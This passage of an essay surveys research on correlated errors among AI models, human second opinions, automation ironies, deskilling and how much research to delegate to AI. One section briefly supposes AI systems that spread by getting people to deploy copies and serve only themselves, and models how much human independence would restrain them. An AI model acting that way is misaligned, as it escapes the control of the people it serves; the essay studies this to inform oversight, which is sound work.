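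*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts directly with each other, which avoided the problem of the shared outcome. On 113 questions, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 tended to give similar forecasts, while Grok 4's differed more. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate of five models, but leaving it out of the best combination of five forecasts lowered the score by 1.7 points, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. The sample was small, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the results suggest that someone who already has two similar advisers should look for a third who differs from them.

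Combining models can help even when they make some of the same mistakes. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) used older questions to work out how much weight to give each of 15 models. The weighted combination then beat each individual model on 94 questions whose answers came out too late to be in any model's training data.

### Shared errors in newer models

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested more recent models as judges. Each model picked the better of two responses to a request, and the researchers compared its choices with trusted answers. Two judges that chose at random would have uncorrelated errors on this test, so Spiro's problem doesn't arise. The table shows results for 400 pairs of responses.

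| Judges | Number | Average *r* | Worth in independent judges | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Gemini models | 3 | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| Small open-weight models | 5 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| All of these together | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, but they shared more of their errors than Google's three Gemini models did. Although they were rarely wrong, they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

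Strong and weak models shared few errors (average correlation 0.07), so adding the weak models made the panel much more independent. But the majority vote of all eleven models was right slightly less often than that of the best three. Hossain and colleagues warn that the formula measures independent information and does not predict how often a majority will be right.

Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes consistently. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of them and chose the same wrong answer on 10, nearly twice as many as chance would produce. When Ding put these questions to the models repeatedly, they usually gave the same answer, so asking a second time would probably not have helped a user notice the mistake. This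 was a small, exploratory check, and the result for Claude Opus 4.7 was not statistically significant. Ding also suspects that a few of the answers listed as correct are wrong, so some of the shared errors may not be errors.

The average correlation between advisers' errors also can't show how often they all fail together. If three advisers are each wrong half the time and their errors are uncorrelated for every pair, all three could be wrong together a quarter of the time, or never. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. Every model was wrong on 17 problems (5.2%), so even someone who consulted all 67 would have had no correct answer to choose from. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. Because 17 is a small count, the true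 rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

In shopping advice, by contrast, models from different providers disagree about what to pick but overlap in what they leave out. Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses*, asked models from OpenAI and Anthropic for product recommendations. Of the brands that either company's models recommended, only about 35% appeared on both lists. Asking the same model twice gave an overlap of 50% to 61%, so switching providers changed the recommendations more than repeating the question did.

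Jack and colleagues then checked the stage at which each brand that neither company's models had recommended had dropped out. The two companies' models dropped a brand at the same stage 95.1% of the time. Chance would have produced 93.0% agreement, because in most cases the brand had never come up in either model's searches or answers. In the few cases where it had come up for at least one model, the stages matched only 14.9% of the time.

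The study is therefore weak evidence that the two systems reject brands for the same reasons. It is better evidence that small regional brands tend to be invisible to both. A couple looking for a savings account might get different banks from each chatbot and hear about a good local one from neither. (The researchers work for a firm with a commercial interest in how AI systems present brands.)

### Similar systems or hard questions?

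Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that nobody can measure monoculture without first deciding how often independent systems would agree. If some questions are very hard, even unrelated systems will fail on the same ones. They reanalysed data from the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used, this time allowing for differences in question difficulty. Much of the unexpected agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less often than expected.

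However, they had to estimate the difficulty of each question from the models' own answers. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, those models hardly seemed alike, because any question they all failed counted as hard. When the researchers added other companies' models, some of which could answer those questions, the similarity among OpenAI's models reappeared. By the same logic, if nearly every model has the same blind spot, this method will count the questions it affects as hard. Jo and colleagues say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

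Hossain and colleagues also controlled for question difficulty, which they measured using the weaker models' answers, and the correlation among the strong models barely changed. This is evidence against the idea that difficulty explains all of the correlation. But the weaker models' answers may be a poor measure of which questions are hard for strong models.

The woman with the rare bone disease gets bad advice from both chatbots, and what she should do next depends on why. If nobody could spot the disease on this scan, she needs a better test, because another adviser would miss it too. If AI systems share a blind spot, a doctor or an AI system built differently might catch the disease.

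Missing data can give different models the same blind spots. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies mathematically what happens when several models learn from one dataset. If the data contain nobody with the woman's disease, every model may fail her, because nothing in the data distinguishes it from ordinary wear. Training another model on the same data won't help, but collecting more data may. If the data do contain such patients, chance variations in training can lead models to fail on different people, so a second model trained on the same records can be a useful check.

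Users might be able to test whether AI systems are independent instead of relying on company names. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how well a file-compression method could exploit patterns shared by two models' writing. They then compared how often pairs of 38 models gave the same wrong answers on other tasks, allowing for how tempting each wrong answer was. The pairs whose writing differed most had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the pairs whose writing differed least. The relationship is too loose to predict much about any particular pair, but a hospital choosing several AI systems could use it to draw up a shortlist.

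### A defence of monoculture

Even if AI systems make the same mistakes, this may do less harm than critics fear. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) defends monoculture in a narrower sense, where everyone uses the same algorithm for a certain type of decision, with hiring as the main example.

The best-known objection is that if firms all use the same algorithm, a candidate it ranks low will be rejected everywhere. A simulation by Kim and colleagues, in which each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of its applicants, seems to support this. If the firms had ranked people at random, only about one applicant in 300 would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about one in five got none.

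Hedden and Raghavan reply that interviews matter mainly because they lead to jobs, and that the number of jobs doesn't depend on the algorithm. If two firms each hire one of three candidates, one person goes without a job whether or not the firms rank them the same way. If the firms share a ranking, the second firm hires the second-ranked candidate because the first firm has already hired the top one. Monoculture may change who goes without a job, but Hedden and Raghavan see no general reason to expect disadvantaged groups to do worse.

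This reply works only if the number of opportunities is fixed, which isn't true of medical advice. When every chatbot misses the woman's disease, nobody else gets the diagnosis in her place, so monoculture can increase the total number of people harmed. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine to future research.

They also reject two objections about agency, meaning people's power to improve their own chances. The first is that a rejected applicant can't do better at the next firm if it uses the same algorithm. They reply that any decent algorithm would take account of new skills and qualifications, and that having to apply to many firms favours people with time and money. The second, opposite objection is that an applicant who games a single algorithm gains an advantage at every firm that uses it. They reply that with many algorithms, an applicant can still pick one firm and game its algorithm.

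But Hedden and Raghavan accept that monoculture can waste information. Several algorithms with different errors contain more information together than any one does alone. Using several can also lead to more discoveries over time. If a few recruiters scroll past a good candidate, a hiring platform may stop showing her and never detect its mistake, while a rival platform with different records might still show her.

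Hedden and Raghavan prove a version of this for a simple case with two options, where everyone chooses the one that has done better so far. If everybody shares their results, an unlucky start can lead them all to abandon the better option permanently. Groups that don't share results with each other are less likely to all miss it, given enough time, because some will probably have better luck.

Hedden and Raghavan think a more sophisticated monoculture could meet the objection by combining many algorithms into one, called an ensemble. It could, for example, average the algorithms' scores for each candidate. In their simulations of hiring from 1,000 candidates, firms that shared an ensemble hired the best people. Firms with separate algorithms did almost as well, and firms that shared one ordinary algorithm did worst. The ensemble did best because it used all the available information in every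 decision. In simulations of learning over many rounds, it also led to better choices than separate algorithms did, and society learned about as much.

Hedden and Raghavan admit that an ensemble may be hard to build, because someone has to keep collecting the data and developing every algorithm in it. Their simulations also assumed that the algorithms' errors were independent, which they consider implausible in practice. Combining GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 would not make the models' errors less similar.

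### Who runs the combined system?

Hedden and Raghavan mostly judge a system by its results, such as the quality of the people hired. Their case for ensembles doesn't settle the question of control, because whoever runs the ensemble still decides which algorithms it includes, how much weight each gets, what goal it serves and when to change it.

Suppose the couple's financial provider replaces its AI system with an ensemble of ten. Their plan may well improve, and they would gain some control if it helped them reach their goals more reliably. But the provider could give extra weight to the algorithms that favour its own funds. If everyone used the same ensemble, the couple would have no outside plan to compare with theirs and nowhere else to take their money.

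An ensemble can also hide disagreement. If seven of the ten algorithms recommend paying into a pension and three recommend keeping cash, the couple may see only a finished plan that puts most of their money into pensions. If they had heard from three separate advisers who disagreed, they might have asked why, and then might have mentioned that the wife hoped to work part-time. The provider could fix this by showing them what each algorithm recommended, but the provider would decide whether to do so.

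A single system may be easier to control in one respect. Hedden and Raghavan point out that discrimination is easier to detect when one algorithm makes every decision than when it results from dozens of algorithms interacting. A public body could run the ensemble, let outsiders inspect it and answer to voters for its goals. This would give citizens some collective control, but a couple who disagreed with the majority would still have no alternative.

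Users can also make a rough ensemble by asking several AI systems the same question. They decide which systems to ask and how much weight to give each answer, and they can see where the answers differ. If the answers agree, users should be only a little more confident than they were after the first one, unless they have reason to think that the systems would make different mistakes.

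## What can a human provider add that another AI cannot?

Someone who has asked three AI systems the same question and got much the same answer from each may learn more from a person than from a fourth system. Premise 5 of the second argument is the stronger claim that some of the providers people turn to must be human. For the woman with the bad knee, that would mean seeing a surgeon.

A surgeon may make different mistakes from a chatbot. She can bend a patient's knee, press on it and watch the patient walk, which gives her evidence the chatbot never had. She is also personally accountable for her advice, because patients can sue her and a regulator can take away her licence. Her colleagues can question her reasons. If a cyberattack took down every AI system in the hospital, she could still treat patients.

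Another AI system could supply part of what a human provider adds. A hospital with a downloaded model can keep working if an AI company withdraws its service, and a system with a camera could watch a patient walk. A human surgeon is harder to replace if all AI systems fail together, or if patients want advice from someone who could lose their career over bad advice.

A surgeon's accountability protects the patient only if the surgeon really makes the decision. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a machine they barely controlled, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. A surgeon who signs off on fifty AI recommendations an hour is in that position.

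### When the person is usually wrong

The main argument against human providers is that they may be slower and worse. A patient can wait weeks for an appointment and then get a less accurate answer than the AI on her phone would have given her.

In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, an AI system that works through a case in steps. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) explains that MAI-DxO simulates a panel of clinical experts who decide what to ask the patient and which tests to order, then revise their diagnosis as results come in. The test used 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. An earlier paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), says that a separate language model, the "Gatekeeper", held each case file and revealed information only when the doctor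 or AI system asked for it.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reported that the system was right in 83% of these cases, compared with 36% for physicians who could use textbooks and online references. Without references, the physicians were right in 22%, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

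The comparison puts the physicians at a disadvantage. They were generalists working alone, and in practice a generalist with such a baffling patient would call a specialist. Nobody could physically examine the simulated patients. But a gap of 33 percentage points on fairly typical cases is too large for the choice of cases alone to explain.

It also limits what a second opinion from such a physician could add. In 100 of the hard cases, the AI would get 17 wrong. If the physician's errors were independent of the AI's, the physician would be right in about 6 of those 17, but wrong in about 53 of the 83 that the AI got right. So when exactly one was right, the AI would be right nearly nine times out of ten. A patient who heard two different diagnoses would have little reason to prefer the physician's, but the disagreement would be a good reason to ask for another test.

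### When a weaker opinion still helps

People can average estimates, unlike diagnoses, so even a less accurate adviser can improve the result. The three chatbots that estimated the woman's time off work had an error correlation of 0.77. If each chatbot's estimate has an error variance of 1, the average of the three has an error variance of 0.85.

Now add a surgeon's estimate. Let *V* be the variance of the chatbots' average and *H* the surgeon's variance. Let *C* be the covariance between the surgeon's errors and theirs, which here equals the correlation multiplied by the surgeon's typical error. The best combination gives the surgeon a weight of

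(*V* − *C*) / (*V* + *H* − 2*C*)

and leaves an error variance of

(*VH* − *C*²) / (*V* + *H* − 2*C*)

Suppose the surgeon's errors have a correlation of 0.2 with each chatbot's. If she is as accurate as a chatbot, *H* is 1 and *C* is 0.2, and the variance falls from 0.85 to 0.56. If her typical error is twice as large, *H* is 4 and *C* is 0.4, and the variance falls only to 0.80. The typical errors in the table assume that each chatbot's is four weeks.

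| Adviser added to the three chatbots | Correlation with the chatbots | Best weight | Variance left | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | – | 0.85 | 3.7 weeks |
| A fourth, similar chatbot | 0.77 | 25% | 0.83 | 3.6 weeks |
| Equally accurate surgeon | 0.2 | 45% | 0.56 | 3.0 weeks |
| Surgeon with errors twice as large | 0.2 | 11% | 0.80 | 3.6 weeks |
| Equally accurate surgeon | 0.41 | 43% | 0.66 | 3.3 weeks |
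| Surgeon with errors twice as large | 0.41 | 1% | 0.85 | 3.7 weeks |

With a correlation of 0.2, even the weaker surgeon helps slightly more than a fourth chatbot would. But the surgeon helps only if her estimate gets a small weight. If the woman gave all four estimates equal weight, the variance would be 0.88, which is higher than if she had ignored the surgeon.

The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured correlation of 0.41 between the errors of people and AI models, compared with 0.60 between two models, Sonnet and Gemini. The figures come from a study in which 416 online raters judged 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. The people were therefore more independent of the models than the models were of each other. But if the correlation in the example were 0.41,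 the surgeon whose errors are twice as large would add almost nothing, because she helps only when it is below about 0.42.

The 0.41 is only a rough guide because the raters weren't experts, and Shi and colleagues correlated right and wrong answers rather than the sizes of errors in estimates. The 0.77 is also uncertain because Spiro's way of measuring errors probably inflated it. If the chatbots' errors had a correlation of 0.56, like those of the newer models that Hossain and colleagues tested as judges, the weaker surgeon would cut the variance only from 0.71 to 0.68, even with the assumed 0.2.

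People and AI systems may make the same mistakes because the systems learn from what people write, including their misconceptions. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared human and AI predictions in forecasting and social science and found that their errors tended to go in the same direction. Telling the AI to look for factors that others might have missed reduced this tendency but didn't reliably remove it.

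Byun and Wilder also proved that someone who doesn't know how good an AI system is can use its advice in a cautious way that is sure to help, provided the system is at least somewhat informative and its errors are not positively correlated with the person's. As the errors become more alike, the person can be sure of gaining only if the AI is better or their own judgement is worse, and by then they are close to letting the AI decide.

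### People and AI working together

The best combination in the example can never be worse than the chatbots alone, because it can give the surgeon zero weight. But real teams often do worse than their better member.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled the results of 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, a medium-sized gain. But 171 of the 1,955 comparisons also included the AI working alone, and in those the teams did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand. But they found a similar pattern in 2024, when they reviewed mostly older kinds of AI without relying on such agents.

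As *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes, the 2024 review found that a person and an AI together tended to do worse than the better of the two alone when the AI was better, and to do better when the person was. In one study it covered, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and the two together 69%, figures that *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) also gives. In another, on classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. People who are good at a task probably find it easier to tell when to overrule the AI.

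Expertise doesn't guarantee that a human provider will add something another AI cannot. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recounts a trial in which physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In another experiment, radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it.

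The physicians in the first case underused good advice, and the radiologists in the second followed bad advice. A patient needs an expert who can avoid both mistakes, but the expert often cannot tell whether the advice is good.

Shi and colleagues found the same problem among their raters. Without help, groups of three raters were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. When raters first saw a short list of possible answers from Sonnet, that figure fell to 20.6%. They did better on questions that Sonnet got right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed, but they were less useful as a check on Sonnet. The comparison was not a controlled experiment, so the fall may have other causes.

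This suggests that the woman should let the surgeon examine her and reach a view before she mentions the chatbot's recommendation. Waiting won't help if the surgeon has already asked the same chatbot, so it is worth checking whether that has happened.

Suppose she now has two independent opinions that conflict. Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which both Sonnet and unassisted raters made plenty of mistakes. The raters were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so someone who always knew whom to believe would have been right 78.0% of the time instead of Sonnet's 65.3%. The researchers tried to capture this gain with rules that chose between the two answers based on the model's and the raters' confidence. Across 260 set-ups, even the best rule for each one did slightly worse on average than always trusting the better source.

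*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) gives a threshold for how correlated two advisers' errors can be before no way of combining their answers by confidence can beat the better adviser. In its example, two radiologists who trained at the same institution are each 75% accurate, and their errors have a correlation of 0.80. Combining their answers probably can't improve on their individual accuracy, but it could if the correlation were 0.40.

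People may also count the same evidence twice. If the surgeon and the chatbot both rely on the scan, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who neglect this overlap. In its model, when the overlap is not too large, a person with AI can do better than either alone, but only while the AI is good enough to help and not so good that it does better without the person. So the surgeon's second opinion may matter less as AI improves.

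Teams of people and AI may do better if each handles different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains in experiments that divided the work this way, although those experiments may have differed in other ways. The chatbot could list the treatments, the surgeon could examine the knee, and the woman could decide how much pain she would put up with to avoid an operation.

### A fallback that never practises

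Even if nobody gained from a human second opinion, people might still want a human who could take over when AI failed. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Bainbridge explained why such a fallback can fail just when people need it. The paper was about factories and power plants where machines did the routine work and human operators stood by for emergencies.

Designers automate a plant because they think human operators are unreliable, but they leave the operators the tasks they don't know how to automate. An operator who once controlled the plant by hand then spends years watching dials. Physical skills fade without use, and knowledge gets harder to recall. When the operator has to take over, it is usually because something out of the ordinary has gone wrong, so the job takes more skill than normal even though the operator's skills have declined.

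The operator also lacks a feel for what is happening. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to see what the plant was doing. Someone who takes over in a crisis doesn't have that time. Watching for trouble is also hard, because even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a screen where almost nothing happens.

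Operators also have difficulty checking a machine that makes better decisions than they do. Bainbridge asked how an operator could know which of a computer's decisions to accept if the plant uses the computer because human judgement isn't good enough. A physician supervising MAI-DxO on very hard cases would face the same question.

Operators seem to have understood some of this themselves. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where operators switched the process to manual on the night shift when no managers were there. Knowing that they could take over also mattered to operators' pride and their standing with other workers.

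Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. Both cost money, and the paper's final irony is that the plants that hardly ever fail may need to spend the most on training, because their operators get the least practice from real emergencies. Bainbridge also warned that the next generation of operators would never get the chance to learn their skills by running the plant manually, as the first operators did.

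The airline industry deliberately keeps up manual practice. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic and the autopilot switched off. The pilots had not trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. One of them pulled the nose up, the plane stalled, and all 228 people on board died. After finding an increase in manual handling errors, the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines in 2013 to have pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allowed. Pilots also regularly practise emergencies in simulators.

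Practice has to cover the right skills. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. So a hospital that wanted its surgeons to manage without AI would have to let them sometimes decide whom to operate on, as well as operate. The doctors in the colonoscopy studies at least kept doing every examination themselves.

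### Where the next experts come from

The Swedish payments company Klarna could still hire people when it decided it had relied too much on AI for customer service. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg in 2025 that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna wanted customers always to be able to reach a human, but the reversal was only partial because AI continued to handle much of the work.

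It was also an easy case, because many people can answer customers' questions about a late payment, and a newcomer can learn to fairly quickly. A surgeon needs more than ten years of training. If hospitals stopped training surgeons and later regretted it, they couldn't fix the shortage by advertising jobs.

Some 2026 evidence suggests that young people are getting fewer chances to learn. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in the total number of employees.

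Canada doesn't fit the pattern. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) reports that hiring of young people there also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. A weak economy could explain that and part of the fall elsewhere.

Students may also be changing their plans. Undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science in the United States fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, even though overall undergraduate enrolment rose slightly (Business Standard, *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs*, 2026). Over two years, undergraduate programmes in the field lost 18% of their students and graduate programmes lost 27%. The field had grown very fast until recently, so some of the decline may be a correction. But if the decline continues, fewer people will be able to check the software that AI writes.

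Beginners usually learn on simple work, which is often the work AI can already do. A firm that gives this work to a trainee pays for slower results and may lose the employee, once trained, to a rival that paid nothing for the training. Each firm therefore has a reason to leave training to others, even if all would be worse off without experienced staff. AI tutors and simulators could make training cheaper, but somebody would still have to pay trainees while they learned.

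### How much independence to keep

Keeping people who can manage without AI is a kind of insurance against its failure, and a mathematical model can help estimate how many such people are needed. In an appendix to *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) suppose that people either stay independent of AI or rely on it. Independence reduces the number of children they have by a fraction *c*. In a generation when AI fails, which happens with probability *p*, only independent people have children.

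If a share *f* of a population is independent, its numbers are multiplied by 1 − *cf* in a normal generation and by *f*(1 − *c*) in a generation when AI fails. Because growth compounds, the population that does best in the long run is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth:

*p* log[*f*(1 − *c*)] + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *cf*)

At the maximum, the gain from a little more independence equals its cost:

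*p* / *f* = (1 − *p*)*c* / (1 − *cf*)

Multiplying out gives *p* − *pcf* = *cf* − *pcf*, so the model yields a share of *f* = *p*/*c*, capped at the whole population. A population with no independent people would die out at the first failure.

The arithmetic of natural selection also applies to anything that grows by reinvesting what it earns. Suppose a chain of clinics would lose 10% of a clinic's income by keeping it able to run without AI, and AI fails in one year out of 50. The chain should then keep 20% of its clinics able to run without AI. If AI failed in only one year out of 200, the chain should keep only 5% that way.

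This result depends heavily on failures being ruinous. If failures came one year in 50, but the clinics that relied on AI could still earn a fifth of their usual income in a failure year, the same calculation would put the best share of clinics to keep independent at zero. An outage that lasts an afternoon does not justify keeping a whole clinic independent.

Even a share of *p*/*c* may be too small for control. Lo and Zhao imagine AI systems that spread by getting people to deploy copies of them. In their example, systems that serve people grow 20% more slowly than systems that serve only themselves. People can slow the self-serving systems by refusing to deploy them, and Lo and Zhao assume that this penalty is proportional to the share of people who are independent. If everyone were independent, the penalty would be 50%, so more than 40% of people must be independent for it to exceed 20%.

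With an independence cost of 0.3, natural selection would preserve that 40% independent share only if AI failed in at least 12% of human generations. If it failed in 3%, the share would be 10% and the penalty only 5%. So as AI became more dependable, people would keep less independence and be less able to restrain it.

The clinics would have a similar problem. The independent 5% would let some care continue if the AI failed. But suppose the AI works perfectly and its provider doubles the price, or starts to recommend treatments that earn it a commission. The chain can't move all its patients to the independent clinics, and the provider knows it. To have control as Chin and colleagues define it, the chain must be able to reach its own goals reliably, even when the provider wants something else.

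Lo and Zhao's figures are illustrative, and control needn't grow in proportion to the number of independent people. A few hundred skilled inspectors might restrain a whole industry if the law let them shut down an unsafe system. The inspectors would still need skills that AI hadn't eroded. A hospital or firm has little reason to pay for people who mainly benefit others, so Lo and Zhao suggest that institutions may have to preserve more independence than individuals would choose. A government might pay hospitals to train more surgeons than they need while the AI is working, much as many countries pay for military reserves.

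## When can a task be delegated without losing understanding?

When AI can do much of their research, scientists have to decide which skills to keep, much as a hospital decides which rarely needed skills are worth paying surgeons to maintain. Heidari and Mohseni propose a two-part test for deciding which research tasks scientists can hand over.

Researchers should delegate a task only if the scientific community can still understand, defend and contest the result independently, and will keep the skills to do so. Accountable people must also decide which questions matter and what the findings mean. Patients, the public and their institutions decide on the goals and uses of research, while researchers decide how to carry it out and are accountable to their colleagues.

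The first part is about a community, so individuals can delegate a great deal. In medicine, it would allow the woman with the bad knee to hand over her whole decision, as long as enough surgeons still understood knees.

The second part would apply even if an AI system knew exactly what people valued. Heidari and Mohseni compare this to an election. Even if an AI could predict the winner with certainty, citizens would still need to vote, because the winner's authority comes from their deliberating and voting. Critics can point out that scientists and funders already choose most research questions with little input from the people affected, so an AI that gathered everyone's preferences might be more democratic. Heidari and Mohseni would welcome such a tool, but only if people set the standards for judging its proposals and could really reject them.

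### One project from start to finish

Suppose a team wants to know why some people with badly worn knees feel hardly any pain. An AI system could suggest five hundred explanations in an hour, such as differences in nerves or better sleep. Under the test, a named researcher chooses which to pursue and answers for the choice. Heidari and Mohseni ask that she be able to give reasons for it, because her colleagues can check that but can't see whether she really chose or just took the first suggestion. They would also have her list the papers she has read and understood separately from those she only consulted.

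AI can propose methods too, but the team should adopt one only when they understand it well enough to judge whether it suits the question. A researcher who can't program, for example, can't properly check a computer simulation of a knee.

How much of an investigation researchers can delegate to AI depends on where the understanding comes from. In a review of earlier studies, it comes mainly from putting the findings together, so AI can search for and screen the papers. When a researcher spends months getting to know patients and how they live with pain, that relationship is the method, so replacing the researcher with a chatbot would make it a different study.

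The team can delegate more of the work of checking their results than of any other stage. AI can rerun the analysis, test the code on thousands of cases and confirm that every quotation comes from a real interview. It can also correct a mislabelled graph without anyone needing to understand the mistake. But if it finds that the team mixed up two groups of patients and that the conclusion is wrong, the researchers must understand the error and the correction, or they can no longer defend their work. All this assumes that they already understood the investigation. If AI carried out the investigation too, a successful check shows that the result is correct, but not that the researchers understand it.

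The researchers then decide what the results mean, preferably before they see the AI's interpretation, which could influence their own. Once they have worked out their argument, AI can expand and polish the text, provided they can defend everything it adds. In peer review, AI can check statistics, code and references if its use is disclosed, but a human reviewer whose name the editor knows must understand the central argument and take responsibility for the recommendation. AI can also repeat the study independently.

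A doctoral student on the team would have to do more work without AI, including fixing errors, until senior colleagues judged the student competent. Experiments support this rule, because people in them learned little from ready-made answers.

The test is harder to apply to losses that build up slowly. If one team stops doing its own analysis, thousands of others can still do theirs, so each team could pass the test until hardly anyone had the skill. Heidari and Mohseni judge a practice by whether it moves the community towards or away from understanding. This standard would count small losses, but applied strictly, it would forbid almost every kind of delegation. They leave each field to decide how large a gap in understanding it will accept.

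Heidari and Mohseni were comfortable delegating some of the work on their own paper. Heidari wrote the thesis, outline and first draft without AI. But she discloses that she adopted Claude's suggested wording for the two-part test with minor changes, and that Claude drafted several later revisions for her to edit. By the paper's standard, this is acceptable if she and Mohseni can defend the argument without Claude.

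### Using a result before anyone can explain it

Suppose an AI system finds that a blood-pressure drug also relieves knee pain. Trials confirm the effect, but nobody knows why the drug works. Doctors could still prescribe it. Under Heidari and Mohseni's proposal, the paper reporting the finding would state that no human can yet explain it. If other researchers later relied on the finding to propose the drug for hip pain, they would have to say that it was still unexplained. Readers could then see which arguments rested on findings that nobody understood.

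Explaining such findings would count as research in its own right, and funders would pay for it. Since researchers can't explain everything, they would give priority to three kinds of finding:

- those whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse
- those on which many other findings depend
- those that affect decisions about which questions matter and what results mean for people

If millions of people were taking the blood-pressure drug, it would take priority over a theorem that nobody had used.

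Colleagues can check a label by asking for the explanation. However, a label that records only whether *any* human can explain a result would not distinguish a finding that one specialist understands from one that every medical student learns.

### When waiting to understand costs lives

Suppose AI working alone could find a cure for a fatal disease in two years, while a team that insisted on understanding the research as it went along would need five. If the disease kills 100,000 people a year, 300,000 people could die during the three extra years. It would be hard to justify that delay to patients by saying that the scientific community needed to keep up its skills.

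Heidari and Mohseni's first reply is that their test determines which findings count as understood, not which treatments people may use. But in this example the delay comes earlier, while researchers are still looking for the cure.

Their second reply is that people who use something nobody understands are less able to foresee and correct its consequences. That is a real drawback, but most dying patients would accept it. The third is that humanity's survival depends on keeping the ability to rebuild or replace the systems it relies on. One cure found by AI would hardly threaten that ability, although leaving all medical research to AI might. A defender could add that understanding one disease helps researchers cure the next. But Heidari and Mohseni assume that AI is better at research than people are, so AI would probably find the next cure sooner too.

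Their last reply is a concession. In an emergency, researchers may leave even the investigation and interpretation entirely to AI under four conditions:

1. The stakes are exceptional.
2. The people with a stake in the research, or their legitimate representatives, agree to it through a democratic process.
3. Those responsible disclose that they have set understanding aside.
4. Explaining the results later gets priority.

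The second part of the test still applies, so people would go on deciding which disease the AI worked on and how to use the cure.

The first condition is difficult to apply. Cancer kills nearly ten million people a year. If that counts as exceptional, most cancer research could qualify indefinitely. If only sudden emergencies such as pandemics qualify, someone has to explain why deaths from familiar diseases matter less. The last condition would also be easy to neglect, because after the emergency, the researchers who could explain the old cure might save more lives by helping to find a new one.

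A society could set aside a fixed share of its research budget for explaining what AI finds and spend the rest on finding cures as fast as possible. Spending that share on explanation would still mean fewer cures. Heidari and Mohseni don't say how many lives understanding is worth. People would have to decide that together under the second part of their test.

### Three other ways to delegate

Lange is concerned with when someone should believe an AI system. If a system has proved more reliable than its user in a particular field, the user should accept its answers by default. There are four exceptions:

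- The question lies outside the field in which people have tested the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or repeated errors.
- A person or another system of similar reliability disagrees.
- The user has evidence that the system may not have considered.

For example, a doctor might normally accept the reading of an AI system that has passed clinical trials on adults' knee X-rays. She shouldn't do so if the patient is ten years old or mentions a fall that isn't in the records.

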